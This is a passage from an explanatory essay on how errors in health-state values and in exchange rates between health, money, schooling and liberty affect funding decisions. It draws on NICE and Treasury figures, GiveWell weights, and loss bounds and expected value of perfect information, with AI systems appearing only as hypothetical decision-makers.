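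The time horizon and the discount rate can also matter more than most errors in health-state values. At a discount rate of 3.5%, a steady benefit lasting 40 years counts as 22.1 years of benefit. Ending the calculation after 10 years would reduce this to 8.6, and lowering the rate to 1.5% over the full 40 years would raise it to 30.4. Longer trials would not settle the discount rate, because it is partly a moral weight.

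When analysts compare two treatments with the same questionnaire, uncertainty about the treatment's effect is usually larger than uncertainty about health-state values. If most of the benefit lies in the future, uncertainty in projecting it can matter more than either. The direct evidence for this ranking is fairly thin, since Schouten and colleagues studied only two trials, both in chronic illness, and the countries involved had similar preferences. Kharroubi and colleagues cite compatible earlier work, which found that uncertainty about the decrements hardly affected the interval around a QALY gain.

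The ranking can change when a treatment relieves severe illness, because value sets differ most for severe health states. Schouten and colleagues mention a study of Swedish patients with rheumatoid arthritis in which one year of treatment gained 0.06 QALYs with the US value set and 0.09 with the UK one.

### Which errors cancel

Random error comes from chance in who takes part in a survey. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. Systematic error pushes the answers in a consistent direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it. For instance, the EQ-5D does not measure eyesight, and surveying more people would not change that.

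Random sampling error in a value set can also become a shared error, because everyone who uses the published value set repeats the same error. An AI system that applied the same value set to 10,000 decisions would not average the error away.

Whether a systematic error matters depends on its shape. Suppose that a value set adds a constant *a* to the value of every state of ill health and multiplies the differences between states by *b*. A state with the correct value *v* then receives *a* + *bv*. If a treatment moves a patient from *v*₁ to *v*₂ for one year, the measured gain is:

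(*a* + *bv*₂) − (*a* + *bv*₁) = *b*(*v*₂ − *v*₁)

The constant cancels out when calculating a gain. If every state is rated 0.05 too high, an improvement from 0.6 to 0.7 appears as one from 0.65 to 0.75, and the gain is still 0.1. The stretch multiplies the gain, so with *b* = 1.2 it would appear as 0.12.

The constant cancels only when both groups live equally long in imperfect health. An extra year of life adds *a* + *bv*, including the whole constant, because being dead still counts as 0. The constant also affects the estimated gain from a complete cure. Full health is fixed at 1, so if an illness is rated 0.05 too mild, the estimated gain is 0.05 too small.

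In the dialysis trial, most of the disagreement between value sets canceled out when the treatment groups were compared. The average patient's two-year total varied by 0.25 QALYs from one value set to another, but the gain from treatment varied by only 0.013. Value sets mattered much more in Pullenayegum and colleagues' study, where they accounted for 93% of the variance in a population's average health, because a population average isn't compared with a second group that would cancel the error.

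A value set that spreads scores over a wider range can give almost the same population average as a narrower one. Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 people in England with the new UK value set and the earlier one for England. The overall averages differed by only 0.006, because most people were in fairly good health. Among those who described their health as very bad, the average was 0.243 on the UK set and 0.313 on the English one. Restoring a person with the average score in that group to full health for a year would therefore gain 0.757 QALYs on the UK set and 0.687 on the English one, a difference of about 10%. The gap between the richest and poorest areas was also wider on the UK set, at 0.068 compared with 0.059, but the two gaps were almost equal relative to the spread of each scale.

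### What counts as a small error

An error of 0.01 or 0.02 in a health-state value is small, because repeating a large survey could easily produce it. Errors of 0.05 to 0.1 are common when researchers use a smaller survey, a different model or a different group of respondents. An error much above 0.1 is large, though changing the questionnaire or country can produce one.

An error that is small on this scale can still be large relative to a treatment's benefit. Pollard and colleagues warn that the cost per QALY becomes unstable when the gain is small, by which they mean 0.01 QALYs or less. If a treatment costs an extra £200 and gains 0.01 QALYs, each QALY costs £20,000. If the true gain is 0.005, each costs £40,000. They also reject ignoring gains below some minimum, and they are right to, because an average gain of 0.01 could mean that one patient in a hundred gains a whole year of healthy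 life.

| Source of error or disagreement | Typical size in health-state value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing of the population over 20–25 years | up to 0.01 per decrement | Jonker |
| Sampling, about 3,000 respondents | ±0.02 | Devlin and colleagues |
| Sampling, about 600 respondents | ±0.05 | Kharroubi and colleagues |
| Sampling and form of the model together | ±0.07 | Kharroubi and colleagues; Pullenayegum and colleagues |
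| Time trade-off or another direct method | 0.04 (standard deviation between studies) | Balázs and Brodszky |
| Public or patients, thyroid cancer | 0.04 | *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* |
| Two value sets for England, same questionnaire | 0.02 for a typical person; 0.07 in very bad health | Cheng and colleagues |
| Value sets from different countries | up to 0.13 in a trial average | Schouten and colleagues |
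| Time trade-off or a questionnaire | 0.13 (standard deviation between studies) | Balázs and Brodszky |
| Two questionnaires, same people | 0.03 to 0.32 in one study | Balázs and Brodszky |

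## Pricing health against money, schooling, liberty and fairness

Even with perfect QALY estimates, a government deciding whether to spend £1 million on a clinic or a school needs an exchange rate between health and other goods. Governments and charities set these rates by asking people what they would pay for better health, estimating what a health service gives up when it buys a new treatment, surveying the people they hope to help, or letting officials decide. The resulting rates differ much more than most health-state values do.

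### What people would pay

Few people can name a sensible price for their own life, so economists study small risks of death. As GiveWell explains, some researchers look at how much extra pay people need to take a more dangerous job. Others ask people what they would pay to cut their risk of death by, say, 1 in 10,000. Suppose the average answer is £210. Then 10,000 people would together pay £2.1 million for a change that prevents, on average, one death among them. If preventing that death gains 30 QALYs, each QALY is worth £70,000.

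Those inputs are invented, but the British government does value a QALY at £70,000. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), which departments must follow when they appraise major spending, leaves the value of a QALY to separate health guidance. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) gives the value as £70,000 in 2020/21 prices. In November 2024 the health department used this figure to value the health benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417 million, or about 6,000 QALYs.

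The price comes from surveys, which HM Treasury considers potentially unreliable because answers are often biased or inconsistent. The Treasury tells departments to rely on surveys only when they lack robust evidence of what people actually do.

What people will pay also depends on how much money they have. HM Treasury therefore lets analysts count a gain in income for more if it goes to a poorer group:

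welfare weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

An extra £100 for a group with half the median income counts as £246 with an exponent of 1.3, and would count as £200 with an exponent of 1. The exponent matters far more when the income gap is large. For people with a hundredth of the median income, the weight would be about 400 with an exponent of 1.3 and 100 with an exponent of 1.

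### What a health service gives up

The National Health Service (NHS) has a limited budget, so money spent on a new drug is unavailable for other care. Researchers estimate the health lost elsewhere by studying how deaths and illness respond to changes in NHS spending. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites the best-known estimate, by Karl Claxton and colleagues, that £10 million of NHS spending in 2008/09 produced 773 QALYs, or one for every £12,936. The health department rounds this up to £15,000. At that rate, a drug that costs £35,000 per QALY gained takes 2.3 QALYs from other patients for each one it provides.

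The ABPI, the drug industry's British trade association, disputes the £15,000 figure. In *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, it calculates that adjusting for inflation would raise the figure to £19,085. But Vallejo-Torres and colleagues point out that the figure estimates the health system's productivity, and that adjusting it for inflation assumes nothing else has changed. The adjustment will be wrong if the NHS has become better or worse at turning money into health.

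These estimates are for spending at the margin, meaning the last few million pounds. *Beyond the Margin* (2026) puts the average cost per QALY higher, at £30,300 to £44,150. This is surprising, because a health service that bought the most cost-effective treatments first would have an average cost below its marginal cost. One explanation in the paper is inefficiency. Another is that the NHS spends a lot on the dignity and welfare of people who cannot gain many QALYs, in which case some of the money buys a good that QALYs omit. A decision to move a small part of the budget should still use the marginal cost, because only marginal spending would change.

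Even the marginal cost is an average over many possible cuts. Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026), in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, list programmes against physical inactivity that cost between £495 and £2,754 per QALY. Cutting one of these to pay for a new drug would lose far more health than the £15,000 figure implies.

One calculation can use both the marginal cost of a QALY and society's willingness to pay for one. The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) assesses a cut in the payments that some drug companies make to the NHS. The NHS would lose about £8 million over three years. At a marginal cost of £15,000 per QALY, patients would lose about 503 QALYs. Society's willingness to pay is £70,000 per QALY, which values that loss at about £35 million. British shareholders would gain £2.2 million. The department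 went ahead with the cut anyway, citing benefits it had not priced, such as a stable system for pricing medicines and a trade arrangement with the United States.

Using both prices is consistent, because £15,000 is what it costs the NHS to produce one more QALY and £70,000 is the social value of that QALY. Together they imply that an extra £1 for the NHS produces health worth £4.67. Either the government should spend much more on health care, or at least one of the figures is badly wrong.

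The department also discounts future health by 1.5% a year and other effects by 3.5%. The amount of money that counts the same as one QALY therefore starts at £70,000 but grows by about 2% a year, and after 50 years it is 2.65 times as large.

### A price that ministers set

In April 2026 NICE's standard threshold for new treatments rose from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The earlier range had stood since 1999, according to POST, and the government raised it under its pharmaceuticals arrangement with the United States. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), which explains ministers' new power to set the threshold, calls the threshold "a matter of public policy" that reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments. NICE agrees that the government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends on medicines.

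About three-quarters of the 203 people and organisations who responded to the consultation opposed letting NICE skip consultation when ministers order a change, and many feared political interference.

It is also unclear what the threshold represents. NICE's own guidance used to justify it by the health that a new treatment displaces. That is an empirical quantity, so a minister cannot set it by direction. If the threshold is instead a decision to favour new medicines, it may legitimately differ from £15,000, but other patients then lose health as a result. Cross and colleagues cite an estimate that the drugs NICE approved between 2000 and 2020 gained 3.75 million years of healthy life but caused the loss of 5 million elsewhere.

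### Asking the people affected

GiveWell's moral weights for poor countries have changed with the people it asked. In early 2019 they mainly reflected its staff's values. Averting a child's death counted as much as doubling one person's consumption for 48 years, and averting an adult's death counted as much as doubling it for 85 years. GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, who valued saving lives more highly and put children ahead of adults. It raised both figures to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and used their answers to vary the weight by age, with 84 for a newborn, 134 for a child aged five to nine and 12 for someone over 80.

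A child's life therefore more than doubled in value relative to income, although no programme had become better at saving children. GiveWell also had no direct survey evidence for its weight on illness. It divided the value of averting a death at each age by the years a person of that age has left, averaged the results for ages ten and over, and got 2.3 doublings of consumption per year of healthy life.

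Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, reached a similar rate after it doubled the weight it gives health relative to income. It now values a DALY at 2 natural log units of income, which equals 2.9 doublings because one doubling is 0.69 log units. Open Philanthropy also expresses this as $100,000, which holds for someone who earns $50,000 a year. On a log scale, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times more to someone who lives on $500 a year, so 2 log units come to only $1,000 at that income. An exchange rate between QALYs and dollars therefore needs to specify the income of the people whose dollars are counted.

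Since late 2025 GiveWell has used two rates to compare saving lives with raising incomes. Under its standard weights, saving a life is worth about 100 times as much as doubling a person's income for a year. For a new set of programmes that raise incomes, GiveWell (2025) uses a multiple of 50, and it has set aside up to $10 million for them in the first year. Some of its staff and donors, and some of the people its grants help, value income more than the standard weights imply.

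Surveys sometimes yield no exchange rate between health and money. When IDinsight asked people in 2025 to choose between cash for some people and family planning for a young woman, nearly all said no amount of cash would change their minds. Many gave the same answer about anaemia in children. The interviewers had tried several ways to make hypothetical questions feel more real, but the answers about saving lives were no more consistent than in 2019.

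### Schooling and liberty

GiveWell has no weight for a year of schooling or a day of liberty, and neither appears in HM Treasury's list of costs and benefits to value. HM Treasury does count skills as a way to raise productivity, which suggests one could price schooling by the income it brings.

Suppose a year of school raises a child's income by 10% for 40 years. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, a 10% rise is worth 0.1375 doublings a year, or 5.5 doublings over the 40 years. At GiveWell's rate of 2.3 doublings per year of healthy life, the year of schooling is worth about 2.4 QALYs. If the extra income starts in ten years and the analyst discounts it at 3.5%, the value falls to 0.94 QALYs. If a low-quality school raises income by only 2%, the discounted value falls to 0.19.

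The weight of 0.25 in the schooling example is therefore possible, but so are weights several times larger. Most of this variation comes from facts about schools and from the discount rate, and better evidence could resolve some of it. The method also leaves out the benefits of schooling other than income, such as being able to read a contract or choose a different life from one's parents'.

Liberty is harder to price through income, but a decision can still imply an upper limit on its price. If a health authority quarantines 10,000 people for 14 days to save 50 QALYs, it acts as though a day of liberty is worth at most 50/140,000 of a QALY, or about three hours of full health. At £70,000 per QALY, that is £25. HM Treasury recommends similar reasoning for benefits that analysts cannot price. They work out what the benefit would have to be worth for the project to break even, then judge whether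 that is plausible. Someone who thinks £25 is far too low for a day's confinement has a reason to reject the quarantine, even without an exact price for liberty.

### Fairness weights

Exchange rates can also depend on who benefits. NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by people with severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. To measure severity, it estimates how many QALYs patients with the condition can expect under existing care, and compares this with people of the same age and sex who don't have it. The difference is the absolute shortfall. Dividing it by the total for people without the condition gives the proportional shortfall. When NICE introduced the modifier in 2022, it set these cutoffs:

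| Weight on each QALY gained | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 12 QALYs | under 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to under 18 QALYs | 0.85 to under 0.95 |
| 1.7 | 18 QALYs or more | 0.95 or more |

Patients get the higher of the two weights they qualify for, one based on absolute shortfall and the other on proportional shortfall. A young patient who can expect 4 QALYs instead of 22 has an absolute shortfall of 18 and gets a weight of 1.7, even though the proportional shortfall is 0.82. A patient in their eighties who can expect 0.5 QALYs instead of 4 could never reach the absolute cutoffs, but has a proportional shortfall of 0.875 and gets a weight of 1.2.

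A weight of 1.7 has the same effect as raising the threshold to £42,500–£59,500. ABPI reports that 72% of the eligible topics in its own dataset of NICE appraisals had a weight of 1, which leaves the threshold unchanged. NICE makes no comparable adjustment for poverty, so a QALY counts the same in the richest and poorest areas.

Sharp cutoffs can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a treatment gains 2 QALYs for patients whose absolute shortfall is 17.9 QALYs and whose proportional shortfall is below 0.95. NICE counts the gain as 2.4. If a slightly different value set put the absolute shortfall at 18, the same gain would count as 3.4. NICE commissioned a study of how its new value set would affect the number of decisions that qualify for extra weight.

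The fairness weight needed to justify a policy can be calculated from the QALYs gained and lost. NICE's earlier modifier raised the threshold to £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extended life for patients near death. *NICE's new methods* (Charlton, Lomas and Mitchell, 2022) cites estimates that drugs approved this way between 2009 and 2011 gained those patients 12,401 QALYs a year, while other patients lost between 18,330 and 27,496. The policy was worthwhile only if a QALY near the end of life counts for at least 1.5 to 2.2 ordinary ones. The lower and upper estimates of the loss both correspond to about £550 million of spending, at £30,000 and £20,000 per QALY respectively. At £15,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 36,700 QALYs and the required weight about 3. People who agree about fairness could therefore disagree about the policy because they disagree about how much health the NHS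 produces per pound.

### How far apart the rates are

| What the rate represents | £ per QALY |
|---|---|
| NHS spending at the margin, 2008/09 | 12,936 |
| The same, as the health department uses it | 15,000 |
| NICE's standard threshold | 25,000–35,000 |
| NHS spending on average | 30,300–44,150 |
| NICE's threshold with the highest severity weight | 42,500–59,500 |
| Society's willingness to pay | 70,000 |
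| NICE's threshold for very rare diseases | 100,000–300,000 |

The highest rate is 23 times the lowest, or 5.4 times without the special threshold for very rare diseases. Disagreements about how to value health are usually smaller. The US and UK value sets differed by a factor of 1.5 on the benefit of treating rheumatoid arthritis, and the most extreme pair of questionnaires in the Hungarian study differed by a factor of 1.7. Only uncertainty about what a treatment does is comparable, as the 95% interval for the lifetime benefit of the new form of dialysis also spanned a factor of 23.

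The rates differ partly for reasons other than error. As POST notes, the £70,000 and NICE's threshold serve different purposes, and there may be good reasons to pay more for rare diseases. A fairer test is to compare rates that should agree. If NICE's threshold is supposed to reflect the care that a new drug displaces, it is 1.7 to 2.3 times too high by the health department's estimate. GiveWell's two rates for income differ by a factor of 2, and its weight for a child's life has changed by more than that. Errors of about twofold therefore seem ordinary in exchange rates between health and other goods, though one would be surprising in a health-state value from a good survey.

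### What would make a weight wrong

Calling any of these weights an error assumes that there is a correct weight. There may be moral facts, in which case a weight is wrong if it doesn't match them. This view fits GiveWell's wish for a clearer rationale for its weights. But nobody has a way to measure such facts, and people who agree about every consequence of a programme can still disagree about its value. In *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, a 2025 episode of GiveWell's podcast, a speaker described the trade-off between health and income as a philosophical question without "clear true answers".

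Another possibility is that the correct weight is the one people would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. Evidence can help show what that weight is. For example, if most supporters of a high price for cancer drugs changed their minds on hearing which services would lose money, that would count against the price. IDinsight recommends that future surveys let people deliberate together, partly because quick answers depend so much on how the interviewer frames the question. The main problem is that people may still disagree after careful thought, and deciding whose reflection counts is also a moral question.

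A third candidate, and the easiest to apply, is a public standard that a legitimate authority has adopted. If an AI system assesses treatments for the NHS and uses £60,000 per QALY where the rules require £25,000–£35,000, it has made an error that anyone can check. But a standard can be unjust or mistaken. On this view, the correct weight changed when the threshold rose in April 2026, although nobody's health or values had changed. Critics who say that the new threshold is too high are judging the rules against either a moral fact or what the public would endorse if it understood the consequences.

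When a system acts for a public body, it makes sense to use the public standard to judge whether the system did its job, and one of the other two to judge whether the job was worth doing. The size of the error may differ greatly depending on which standard is used.

### When no single weight is correct

There may also be no uniquely correct weight, as GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* accepts. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has defended a bolder version of this idea. Imagine an AI system that shapes the whole future by maximising

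U = *q*P + (1 − *q*)H

where P measures how far people's preferences are satisfied and H measures their pleasure. Armstrong argues that any *q* between 5% and 95% leads to an acceptable future. The futures would differ enormously, but none would be a disaster, because each good would still get some attention. The danger lies near the ends. With *q* close to 0, people might be happy but have no say in anything, and with *q* close to 1 they might get what they choose and be miserable.

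The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that the boundaries are arbitrary and asked why 5% is far enough from zero if *q* = 0 would be a disaster. Suppose that moving from *q* = 1 to *q* = 5% halves P, and that P turns out to be the correct measure of value. The move would then destroy half the value of the future, which is as bad in expectation as a 50% risk of human extinction, a risk few people would call acceptable.

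Armstrong replied that human preferences are too poorly defined for any value of *q* to be the true one, and that people can judge a value only by their other preferences. He conceded that his argument was informal and that a different way of combining the goods might be better. His reply answers Dai only if there is no fact about which measure is correct. Anyone who thinks there might be such a fact still has to worry about the loss. But Armstrong's warning about the ends of the range does apply to ordinary budgets, where leaving out a good sets its weight at zero.

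The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a more precise account of how two options can lack an exact exchange rate. A well-informed official might think hard about the earlier choice between 300 QALYs and a package of 200 QALYs and 500 years of schooling, and find neither better. If the options were exactly equal, one extra QALY would make the first better. But an official who found the choice hard at 300 QALYs would probably find it just as hard at 301. This suggests that the options are not equal, even though neither is better.

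One explanation is that the official doesn't know which is better. Another is that health and schooling cannot be compared. Chang rejects the second because 300 QALYs are plainly better than 200 QALYs plus a single day of school, and adding schooling in small steps should not suddenly make comparison impossible. Chang proposes instead that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

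Parity would replace the single correct weight with a range. If every weight from 0.1 to 0.4 for a year of schooling is reasonable, the package scores anywhere from 250 to 400, and the other option, which scores 300, is neither better nor worse. Using a weight of 0.3 is then not an error, but using a weight of 2 is, because it falls outside the range.

Even so, a chooser can go wrong by switching between weights within the range. Suppose an AI system starts with a programme worth 301 QALYs, swaps it for the schooling package, and later swaps that for a programme worth 300. Each swap is permissible on its own, but together they lose one QALY. This is a reason for a system that makes thousands of decisions to settle on one weight, or at least to keep track of its earlier choices, but it is not evidence that the chosen weight is the only correct one.

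### Refusing to trade

Some people reject exchange rates for certain goods. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gives basic liberties priority over economic gains, so no amount of wealth can justify taking away freedom of speech. Similarly, respondents in IDinsight's 2019 survey *Measuring people's preferences* often said that no sum of money could justify passing up the chance to save a life.

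The usual reply is that budgets trade these goods anyway. A government that pays for a school could have used the money to prevent a few more deaths, and a government that cuts legal aid accepts that some innocent people will lose their liberty. HM Treasury adds that leaving the risk of death unpriced would in effect treat safety as worthless. A government that put life strictly first would also never pay for schools or parks, except where they saved lives, because it could always spend the money on reducing the risk of death slightly further.

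This reply is convincing about how much to spend on protecting life and liberty, but weaker as a defence of violating somebody's rights. A hospital that refuses to kill one patient for organs that would save five others may have ruled the option out before comparing scores, without putting a price on the patient's life. No budget forces it to make that comparison. An observer could calculate a price from the refusal, but that wouldn't show that the hospital used one, or that it would kill the patient to save enough people.

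Absolute rules against trading liberty for health are hard to apply when the outcome is uncertain. Any system for detaining dangerous psychiatric patients will sometimes detain a person who would have harmed no one. Forbidding that risk entirely would abolish such detention. A defender of absolute rights who instead permits a 1% risk has to justify choosing 1% over 2%, presumably by citing the harm that detention prevents, which means weighing liberty against health.

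## When a wrong weight changes the choice, and what that costs

In the schooling example, an AI system can fund option A, which yields 300 QALYs, or option B, which yields 200 QALYs and 500 extra years of schooling. If a year of schooling has a weight of *w*, B scores 200 + 500*w*. The two options tie when:

200 + 500*w* = 300, so *w* = 0.20

This is the switching value. With any weight above 0.20 the system funds B, and with any weight below it the system funds A.

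At the correct weight of 0.25, B is worth 325 QALYs. A system that uses 0.225 scores B at 312.5, still chooses it and loses nothing. A system that uses 0.19 scores B at 295 and chooses A, so it loses 25 QALYs, or 7.7% of the 325 that B would have provided. Any lower weight leads to the same loss, because the system still funds A.

Overestimates do no harm in this case. A system that gave schooling a weight of 2.5, ten times too high, would still fund B. But if B yielded only 30 QALYs along with the schooling, the same weight would lead the system to choose B, worth 155 QALYs, over a programme worth 300.

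*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives a similar example from machine learning of good choices based on wrong values. A program repeatedly chooses between action X, which has a reward of 20, and action Y, which has a reward of 18. It estimates the rewards with a model in which X's reward is always three times Y's. Whatever the program learns, its estimate for at least one action will be wrong by 8.5 or more, although the true rewards differ by only 2. It still makes the best choice every time, because the model always ranks X higher. If the rewards were swapped, the program would pick the worse action every time.

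The cost per QALY gained is also a switching value. The treatment in the earlier example cost £30,000 more than the alternative and gained 1.7 QALYs, or about £17,600 per QALY, so it is worth buying if a QALY is worth more than that. The choice is therefore the same at NICE's threshold of £25,000–£35,000 and at the £70,000 that represents society's willingness to pay, which is at least twice as high. It changes at £15,000, the health department's estimate of what the NHS would spend to gain a QALY elsewhere. If that estimate is right, the £30,000 would have gained other patients 2 QALYs, and buying the treatment loses 0.3 QALYs per patient treated.

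Some choices have a switching value so far from the weight in use that uncertainty about the weight hardly matters. On GiveWell's weights, the malaria programme scored 12,700 and the clubfoot programme, which averts 1,185 years of healthy life lost to disability, scored about 2,725. If the two cost the same, GiveWell would favour the clubfoot programme only if it valued each of those years at more than about 10.7 units instead of 2.3. The weight would have to be wrong by a factor of almost five to change the choice, whereas twofold errors are common in exchange rates between health and other goods.

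### When several weights are wrong

Calculating a single switching value means assuming that all the other weights are right. Suppose that B instead yields 100 QALYs, 500 years of schooling and a year of doubled income for each of 250 people, and that the correct weight for each year of doubled income is 0.4. B is still worth 325 QALYs (100 + 125 + 100). If only one weight is wrong, A wins only if the schooling weight is at least 20% too low or the income weight is at least 25% too low. But if both are 12% too low, B scores 298 and the system chooses A. An analyst who tested the weights one at a time would have thought the choice safer than it was.

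Barron and Schmidt (1988), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Additive Multiattribute Value Models*, give two procedures for finding the smallest change to a whole set of weights that makes a rival option tie with the favourite. One starts from equal weights. The other starts from any weights the analyst chooses and minimises the sum of the squared changes. If we apply the second procedure to percentage changes in the example, the nearest tie comes from cutting the weight of schooling by 12.2% and the weight of income by 9.8%. The cut to schooling is larger because it contributes more to B's score. Using absolute changes would give a different answer, which would be less useful when the goods come in different units.

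The same procedures can find the nearest weights at which the rival option wins by a set amount, such as 10 QALYs. This is often the better test, since a wrong choice between nearly equal options does very little harm.

### How large the loss can be

The loss has an upper limit that anyone can calculate from the weight errors and the options. Let *w*ᵢ be the correct weight of good *i* and *u*ᵢ the weight the system uses. Let *d*ᵢ be how much more of that good the best option yields than the chosen one, which is negative if it yields less. The loss is then:

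L = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

The system chose the other option, so at its own weights the best option cannot have been ahead:

Σ *u*ᵢ*d*ᵢ ≤ 0

Subtracting a number that is zero or negative cannot make L smaller. Therefore:

L ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ − Σ *u*ᵢ*d*ᵢ = Σ (*w*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ ≤ Σ |*w*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ| × |*d*ᵢ|

The loss is at most the sum, over all goods, of the error in each good's weight times the difference between the two options in that good. The system that used 0.19 for schooling was off by 0.06, and the options differed by 500 years of schooling, so the limit was 30 QALYs. The actual loss was 25 QALYs, 5 below the limit, because the system's scores put A ahead by 5.

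An error in a good's weight adds nothing to the sum if both options provide the same amount of that good. Adding more options raises the limit on the loss only if they differ more from one another. The limit also rises with the scale of the decision. If two policies differ by ten years in the time each of 1,000 patients spends in a health state, an error of only 0.02 in that state's value could lose up to 200 QALYs.

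A different rule limits the loss as a share of the best available value. It requires that no option does any harm and that no weight is negative. Suppose the system overestimates the weight of schooling by a factor *r*, and all its other weights are correct. Let S be an option's correct score and T the score that the system gives it. The overestimate can raise an option's score, but by no more than a factor of *r*:

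S ≤ T ≤ *r*S

The system picks the option with the highest T, so:

*r* × S(chosen) ≥ T(chosen) ≥ T(best) ≥ S(best)

Dividing by *r* shows that the chosen option is worth at least 1/*r* of the best one. The result is the same if the system underestimates the weight by a factor of *r*. With several wrong weights, *r* is the largest error in the exchange rate between any two goods. If every weight is off by up to a share *e*, the worst exchange rate pairs a weight that is too high by *e* with one that is too low by *e*, so the system secures at least:

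(1 − *e*) / (1 + *e*)

That comes to 82% of the best value for errors of up to 10%, 67% for errors of up to 20%, and 33% for errors of up to 50%.

Losses this large occur only when the options provide almost entirely different goods. For example, one programme might yield 101 QALYs and another 800 years of schooling, worth 200 QALYs. A system that halved the weight of schooling would value the schooling at 100 QALYs and choose the first programme, getting about half the best value. In the original example, the weight of 0.19 is too low by a factor of 1.32, so under the factor rule the system could get as little as 76% of the best value. It gets 92% because both options include at least 200 QALYs, which an error about schooling can't affect.

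### When benefits and harms nearly cancel

The factor rule fails if an option also does harm. Suppose a quarantine gains 100 QALYs but confines people for a total of 10,500 days, and that a day of confinement correctly counts as a loss of 0.01 QALYs. The confinement does harm equal to 105 QALYs, so the quarantine's net value is −5. A small vaccination campaign would gain 3 QALYs and confine nobody. If the system underestimates the harm of confinement by 10%, it scores the quarantine at +5.5 and chooses it, which results in a net loss of 5 QALYs instead of a gain of 3.

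This happens because the error applies to the full 105 QALYs of harm, while the net value is a small remainder. The limit based on differences still holds, since the loss of 8 QALYs is below 0.001 × 10,500 = 10.5 QALYs.

An analyst could make every number positive by counting the 10,500 days of freedom as a benefit of the vaccination campaign. The campaign would then be worth 108 QALYs and the quarantine 100, so by choosing the quarantine the system would get 93% of the best value, as the factor rule requires. But the loss is still 8 QALYs. Because the percentage depends on which outcome the analyst counts as zero, the loss in QALYs is the safer figure when an option does serious harm.

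Getting the sign of a weight wrong is worse than getting its size slightly wrong. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note on the dangers of AI, points out that small changes to an accurate description of human values usually have small effects, but a single minus sign in front of it would lead a powerful optimiser to the worst possible outcome. Flipping the sign changes a weight by twice its size, so replacing 0.25 with −0.25 is an error of 0.5. With 500 years of schooling at stake, the limit on the loss rises to 250 QALYs.

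### The average loss when the weight is uncertain

In practice, nobody can look up the correct weight to calculate the loss. Suppose the system's owner thinks that the correct weight for a year of schooling is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35. The average is 0.25, so B has an expected value of 325 QALYs and is the better choice. B is the wrong choice if the correct weight is below 0.20, which has a probability of one in four. The loss in those cases ranges from 0 to 25 QALYs and averages 12.5. The expected loss is therefore:

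0.25 × 12.5 = 3.1 QALYs

This is also the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the gain the owner could expect from learning the correct weight before choosing. The owner would then pick A if the weight was below 0.20 and B otherwise, for an average of 328.1 QALYs instead of 325.

The chance of a wrong choice is one in four, but the expected loss is under 1% of the value at stake. The chance of a wrong choice can be high while the expected loss is low because the errors most likely to change a choice are often those that lose the least value. If the range were 0.10 to 0.30, A and B would tie on average and either choice would be wrong half the time, but the expected loss would still be only 12.5 QALYs, about 4% of the total. Doubling the width of the original range, to 0.05 to 0.45, would have a larger effect. The expected loss from choosing B would rise from 3.1 to 14.1 QALYs.

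Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, criticise the usual tests of medical decisions for considering only how likely the choice is to change. Their follow-up, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999), applies the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option was surgery followed by radiotherapy, which gained 108 quality-adjusted weeks. The original analysts had judged the choice sensitive to five inputs, including quality of life after surgery, which could plausibly range from 0.5 to 0.95. But learning the exact value of any one of the five would have gained less than 1.3 weeks on average, and learning every uncertain input at once would have gained 6.1 weeks. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free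 survival after radiotherapy, which the original analysts had not listed as sensitive.

EVPI is also the most that research into a weight can be worth. At £70,000 per QALY, a study of the value of schooling could be worth at most about £219,000 for this one decision. If an AI system uses the same weight for 10,000 similar decisions, the expected loss grows to about 31,000 QALYs, and a much larger study would be worthwhile. No study can provide perfect information if thoughtful people would still disagree after seeing all the evidence, but EVPI still measures how much depends on their disagreement.

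The result depends somewhat on the unit. These figures fix the weight of a QALY at 1 and let the weight of schooling vary. Fixing the weight of schooling at 1 instead gives an expected loss of 18.8 years of schooling, which is 1.4% of B's expected value rather than 1.0%. The choice is the same here, but it could differ if the options were closer in expected value.

### Budgets that can be divided

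Suppose the system can now split its budget between A and B instead of funding only one, and each programme's results are proportional to its funding. Moving 1% of the budget from A to B loses 1 QALY and gains 5 years of schooling. If that is an improvement, so is moving the next 1%, and the system should move everything. A split is therefore never better than the best single programme, and the whole budget should switch from A to B when the weight on a year of schooling rises above 0.20 QALYs.

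A tiny error in the weight can therefore redirect all the money, so a large change in spending is poor evidence of a large loss. If the correct weight is 0.201 and the system uses 0.199, every pound goes to A instead of B, but the loss is only half a QALY out of 300.5 because the programmes are almost equally good at that weight.

Most programmes have diminishing returns. A vaccination campaign reaches the easiest villages first, and each later village costs more. Logarithmic returns are a simple model of this, in which every doubling of a programme's funding adds the same value. Let *s* be the share of the budget spent on health, with the rest spent on schooling, and let *a* and 1 − *a* be their weights. The total value is:

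V = *a* ln(*s*) + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *s*)

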